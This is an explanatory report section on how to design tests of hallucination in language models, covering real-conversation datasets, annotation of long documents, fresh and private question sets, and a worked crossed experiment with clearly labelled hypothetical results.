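*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) argues that questions collected or written by researchers are too simple and too alike to represent ordinary use. Its test, AuthenHallu, uses real conversations people had with chatbots between April and August 2023. Annotators found hallucinations in 251 of 800 responses (31.4%). The rate was 60% for mathematics and other problems with numbers.

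Real conversations need heavy filtering before anyone can grade them. The team started with a million and kept those in English with exactly two questions and two responses. They then removed unsafe conversations, very short or long questions, and groups of requests for stories or code. From the remaining 25,600 conversations, they chose 400 that were typical of their subject. These are closer to real use than a quiz, but they leave out much of what makes real use difficult, including long conversations and unusual requests.

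The grading was also less certain, because real questions have no answer key. Three annotators labelled the first 200 conversations, and their agreement was 0.59, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. One person labelled the other 200. The team also defined hallucination broadly enough to include responses that did not fit the request. In one example, a user asked how to make an illegal drug and the model described the drug instead. That response may be unhelpful or sensibly cautious, but it isn't necessarily false. Without the 85 responses in this category, the hallucination rate falls from 31.4% to about 21%.

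When documents are generated from invented facts, the designer knows every answer and controls every detail, but the writing is less natural. Such documents are better for finding what causes errors, while real conversations are better for estimating how often users encounter them. A designer with a limited budget could run the main experiment on generated or quiz material, then check whether the same kinds of error appear in a small sample of real requests.

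TRIVIA+ is a compromise. Its answers are natural, but Chen and colleagues first looked for questions where a large model's answer shared few words with the reference answer, because they expected more hallucinations there. This saved annotators' time, but it also means that the 35% rate, like SimpleQA's error rates, describes a selected set.

### Long documents against affordable checking

The supporting texts in TRIVIA+ average 9,300 characters, and the longest has 94,000. Eighteen annotators completed two rounds of training before comparing each sentence of an answer with the supporting text. Individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, rising to 89% when two of them agreed.

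Chen and colleagues collected two labels for each sentence in the first part of the data, and up to six if the annotators disagreed. For the rest, they removed the weakest annotators and collected three labels per sentence. A test with short passages would have needed less of this work, but it would have missed that all the detectors did worse on texts of more than 5,000 characters. The plain judge model's score, which combines the share of hallucinations it found with the share of its flags that were right, fell from 0.72 on medium-length texts to 0.62 on these longer ones.

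People and judge models therefore both become less reliable on long documents, where a designer most needs one to check the other. Designers can reduce this problem by recording where each answer appears in the document, so that annotators can start with that page. This helps with wrong dates and names, but less with unsupported additions, because an annotator has to search the whole text to confirm that nothing supports them. Designers can also check a larger share of the long documents than of the short ones. The Network says it is still an open question which steps evaluators with few resources should prioritize.

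### Fixed, fresh and hidden questions

A fixed set of questions lets researchers compare models released years apart, but developers may train on it, deliberately or by accident. Bang and colleagues reduce this risk by generating 5,000 new short questions for each run. To keep the difficulty steady, they sort Wikipedia pages into ten levels by how well connected each page is to others, and draw 500 pages from each level.

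Across three runs, the error rate among attempted answers had an average standard deviation of 1.01 percentage points. That is small compared with the 18-point gap between GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. But Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3 Haiku were only 1.1 points apart, at 50.2% and 51.3%, and a new set of questions could easily reverse their order.

New questions prevent a model from reciting memorized answers, but the facts they ask about are still on Wikipedia. This suits HalluLens, which is meant to test what a model retained from training, but would not suit a test of whether a model can handle unfamiliar material. Bang and colleagues did not generate new questions for tests with supplied texts, because the model writing the answer key could also misread the text. Documents built from invented facts avoid this problem because the answers are set before the documents are written.

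Keeping the questions secret is a third option. The Network recommends private questions or answers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the US standards agency has started a testing programme that keeps its data from developers, beginning with models that handle images and text. The drawback is that outsiders cannot check secret questions for faults the way they did with SimpleQA's.

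A designer can keep a fixed private set of questions for comparisons over time, publish a sample of it for inspection and write a small fresh set each year. If a model does much better on the fixed set than on fresh questions of equal difficulty, the fixed set has probably leaked. Repeating the test also matters because developers keep changing their models. The Box Commons's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) criticises the US draft for treating a test as a single event and giving no advice on when to run it again.

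### A crossed test with 500 questions

Suppose a designer has 500 questions, each with a passage that contains the answer, and wants to know how context and answer length affect the hallucination rate. The designer can run a crossed test, in which the model answers every question under every combination of conditions. OpenHalDet's data format makes such a test easier because it stores the supporting text separately from the question.

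The designer first removes or rewrites questions that make no sense without their passage, and checks that the passages are true. There are then three kinds of context:

- the question's own passage
- no passage
- a passage of similar length from another question, after a check that it does not contain the answer

The prompts also differ in whether they limit answer length. The free condition does not mention length, while the brief condition adds "Answer in no more than 15 words", which leaves room to decline or correct a mistake. This gives six conditions and 3,000 answers per model.

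All six prompts contain the same instruction: "Use any text supplied and anything you already know. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one point, and 'I don't know' scores zero." Keeping the wording fixed avoids the problem in the SQuAD2 experiment, where the instructions changed along with the passage. The designer tests the prompts on a few dozen extra questions, so the 500 stay unused until the final run.

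The grader marks only the answer to the question asked. Other claims in a free-form answer go into a separate count, because a longer answer would otherwise have more chances to be marked wrong. Answers cut off by a token limit also need their own count. The table shows hypothetical results for one model.

| Context | Length | Right | Declined | Wrong | Wrong, share of all | Wrong, share of attempted | Points per 100 questions |
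|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own passage | Free | 460 | 10 | 30 | 6% | 6% | 86 |
| Own passage | Brief | 465 | 10 | 25 | 5% | 5% | 88 |
| No passage | Free | 200 | 150 | 150 | 30% | 43% | 10 |
| No passage | Brief | 205 | 70 | 225 | 45% | 52% | −4 |
| Irrelevant passage | Free | 150 | 290 | 60 | 12% | 29% | 18 |
| Irrelevant passage | Brief | 155 | 220 | 125 | 25% | 45% | 6 |

Removing the passage raises the share of wrong answers from 6% to 30% when length is unrestricted. The designer can learn more by comparing results on each question with and without the passage. If 190 of the model's 460 correct answers with the passage were also correct without it, the other 270 probably depended on the passage. The 190 are weak evidence of how well the model reads.

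Putting an irrelevant passage in place of the missing one lowers the share of wrong answers from 30% to 12%, but the model also gives 50 fewer right answers. The error rate falls because the model declines more questions, including some it could answer from memory. Reporting only the hallucination rate would make irrelevant text look like an improvement.

The passage that contains the answer and the irrelevant passage are about equally long, so comparing results with each shows the effect of having the answer in the prompt while prompt length stays steady. Comparing the passage that contains the answer with no passage changes both prompt length and whether the answer is in the prompt.

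The effect of brevity depends on the context. It lowers the share of wrong answers by 1 point when the model has the right passage, but raises it by 15 points with no passage and by 13 with an irrelevant one. The average effect, a rise of 9 points, does not describe any of the three conditions. Without a passage, the brief instruction led the model to decline 80 fewer questions. It gave 5 more right answers and 75 more wrong ones, and would have scored better by declining every question.

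Because the same questions appear in every condition, the 3,000 answers are not independent, and the designer has to calculate margins of error from paired results. If 95 questions changed from not wrong to wrong under the brief instruction and 20 changed from wrong to not wrong, the 15-point rise has a margin of error of about 4 points. To analyse all six conditions together, the designer can use a mixed model, which accounts for some questions being harder than others. NIST tested this method on 22 language models and three benchmarks and found that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

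The designer should check the grader separately in each condition, since it may treat long and short answers differently. With six conditions, labelling 50 answers in each means 300 per model. That is enough to find a serious fault, but if the grader makes 2 mistakes in 50, its true error rate could plausibly be from under 1% to about 14%. The designer could label more answers in the conditions that matter most for the conclusion.

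The test so far uses only one wording of the brief instruction. Using three wordings, each for a third of the questions, would show whether the effect comes from brevity or from a particular phrase, without requiring more model responses. A stricter test could add a condition in which the model may use only the supplied text.

To compare two models, the designer runs both in all six conditions. If one model makes fewer errors in every condition, the ranking is fairly secure for questions of this kind. If it leads only when the passage is missing and answers are brief, the difference may be that the other model guesses more readily. The report should therefore give the counts for each condition, along with the full prompts, model versions and settings. It should also include every answer and grade unless the questions are secret.
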